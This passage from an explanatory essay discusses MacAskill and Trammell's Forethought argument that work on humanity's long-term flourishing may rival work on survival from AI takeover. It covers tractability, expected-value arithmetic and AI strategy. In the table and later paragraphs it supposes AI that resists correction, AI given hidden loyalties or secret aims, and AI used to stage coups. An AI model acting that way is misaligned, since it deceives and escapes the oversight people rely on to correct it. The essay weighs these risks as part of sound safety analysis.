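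That lack of interest also makes progress harder. Forethought's introduction to the series calls this tractability problem the strongest argument against MacAskill's view, and he gives it as the reason he isn't confident that flourishing deserves more effort than survival. People who learn that AI might kill them may act simply because they want to live. They would need a different reason to care about a moral mistake thousands of years from now, and some would oppose fixing it. For example, companies that profit from AI labour may resist welfare rights for AI systems.

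A single organisation can also do more for survival than for higher goals. A company can fund alignment research and a country can stockpile protective equipment, but rules for space or for digital minds need laws and often treaties. Some decisions about those rules may come only after AI has transformed research, when AI advisers could do in days what people now spend years on, so early work might be irrelevant. In August 2025, MacAskill and Trammell said that work on the most neglected areas looks better if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, is at least three years away, and more than one of those years has now passed.

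The future may also be harder to influence than an average probability suggests. Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of flourishing might think the outcome depends on what people do next. Or they might be 90% sure that humanity has no chance of flourishing and 10% sure that it is almost certain to flourish, in which case little anyone does will affect the outcome. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* models this uncertainty and finds that it makes work on flourishing look about half as promising. That reduction is small compared with a 36-fold or 100-fold difference in scale.

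MacAskill and Trammell's main reason for hope is the history of AI safety. About a decade earlier, they had been very sceptical that anyone could make progress on preventing AI takeover, and there were few places to work or donate. Researchers then found smaller versions of the problem to study in existing AI models, and founded organisations that could employ more people. The same approach might work for flourishing. For example, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decisions could set precedents for larger claims in space.

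They estimate that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival, which roughly cancels its advantage in neglectedness. If flourishing is also about 100 times as large a problem, these figures still favour it by a factor of 10 to 1,000. MacAskill is right to draw a much weaker conclusion, because the tractability estimate is the least certain of the three, and a problem's size is no reason to act if nobody can find anything useful to do.

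The calculation also leaves out people alive today, because it counts only the value of the future after 2100. If Greenblatt is right that an AI takeover would on average kill about half of humanity, reducing the chance of one by one percentage point would save about 40 million people now alive in expectation (0.01 × 0.5 × 8 billion). That benefit doesn't depend on any theory of the far future. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people in the present generally favour survival. Some work on flourishing, such as preventing dictatorship, would help them too, but deciding who owns other galaxies would do little for them.

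### What each aim means for AI

An organisation that wants to raise both factors can work towards several aims, each with its own danger.

| Aim | What it mainly improves | Example | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent AI takeover | *S* | Alignment research | The project that controls AI could gain too much power |
| Prevent concentrated power | *F*, or *S* if the regime would make the future worthless | Several suppliers of military AI | More developers could mean a faster race |
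| Give AI good values | *F*, and the future after a takeover | Training AI to reflect carefully on ethics | An AI that trusts its own values might resist correction |
| Delay irreversible decisions | *F* | Treaties that expire | A rival might not wait |

The first two aims can conflict because someone could align an AI perfectly with a would-be dictator. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) draws on research by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar into how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Military AI might be loyal to one leader instead of to the state's institutions, its makers might give it hidden loyalties, or a few people might have sole access to the most powerful systems. Developers could require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, test it for hidden loyalties, and limit what even their senior executives can do with it. Some of these measures also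 protect against AI takeover, since a test for hidden loyalties might also reveal an AI's own secret aims.

AI safety researchers often aim for corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility protects people from the AI's mistakes but not from bad orders. MacAskill also wants AI to have good, reflective values, so that a superintelligence would lead humanity towards viatopia if people kept control, and would still produce a good future if they lost it.

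Suppose, with *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1, that the other 20% of futures are AI takeovers worth nothing. If better values made those futures worth 0.02, the expected value would rise from 0.08 to 0.084. Cutting the risk of takeover from 20% to 16% would achieve the same. But if an AI with strong values of its own were harder to correct, and this raised the risk of takeover to 25%, the benefit would disappear:

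0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.08

Delay would give people more time to work out which values and institutions they want. Countries could ban claims on other star systems until they have an international agreement, and could put an expiry date on major new laws about AI. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with an interim agreement and started negotiating a permanent one five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

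Slowing AI development would delay many of these decisions at once. Each country has a reason to keep going if it thinks its rivals will, but MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would prefer to avoid an economy that doubles every six months. They may be able to cooperate if they can watch each other's progress and respond. The United States could also offer to share power and benefits. A guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is much better for most people than an 80% chance of all of it.

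A country with a large lead in AI could slow down without falling behind, but the lead could also make that country too powerful. Suppose that putting a single project in charge of superintelligence would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% but lower *F* from 0.1 to 0.08, because the project's leaders might never give up power. The project would be the better choice under Maxipok, but the expected value would fall from 0.08 to 0.072. The project would be worthwhile only if *F* stayed above about 0.089. MacAskill would keep *F* high by dividing power among several companies in the leading country, among the members of a coalition of democracies, or among all countries in a global project.
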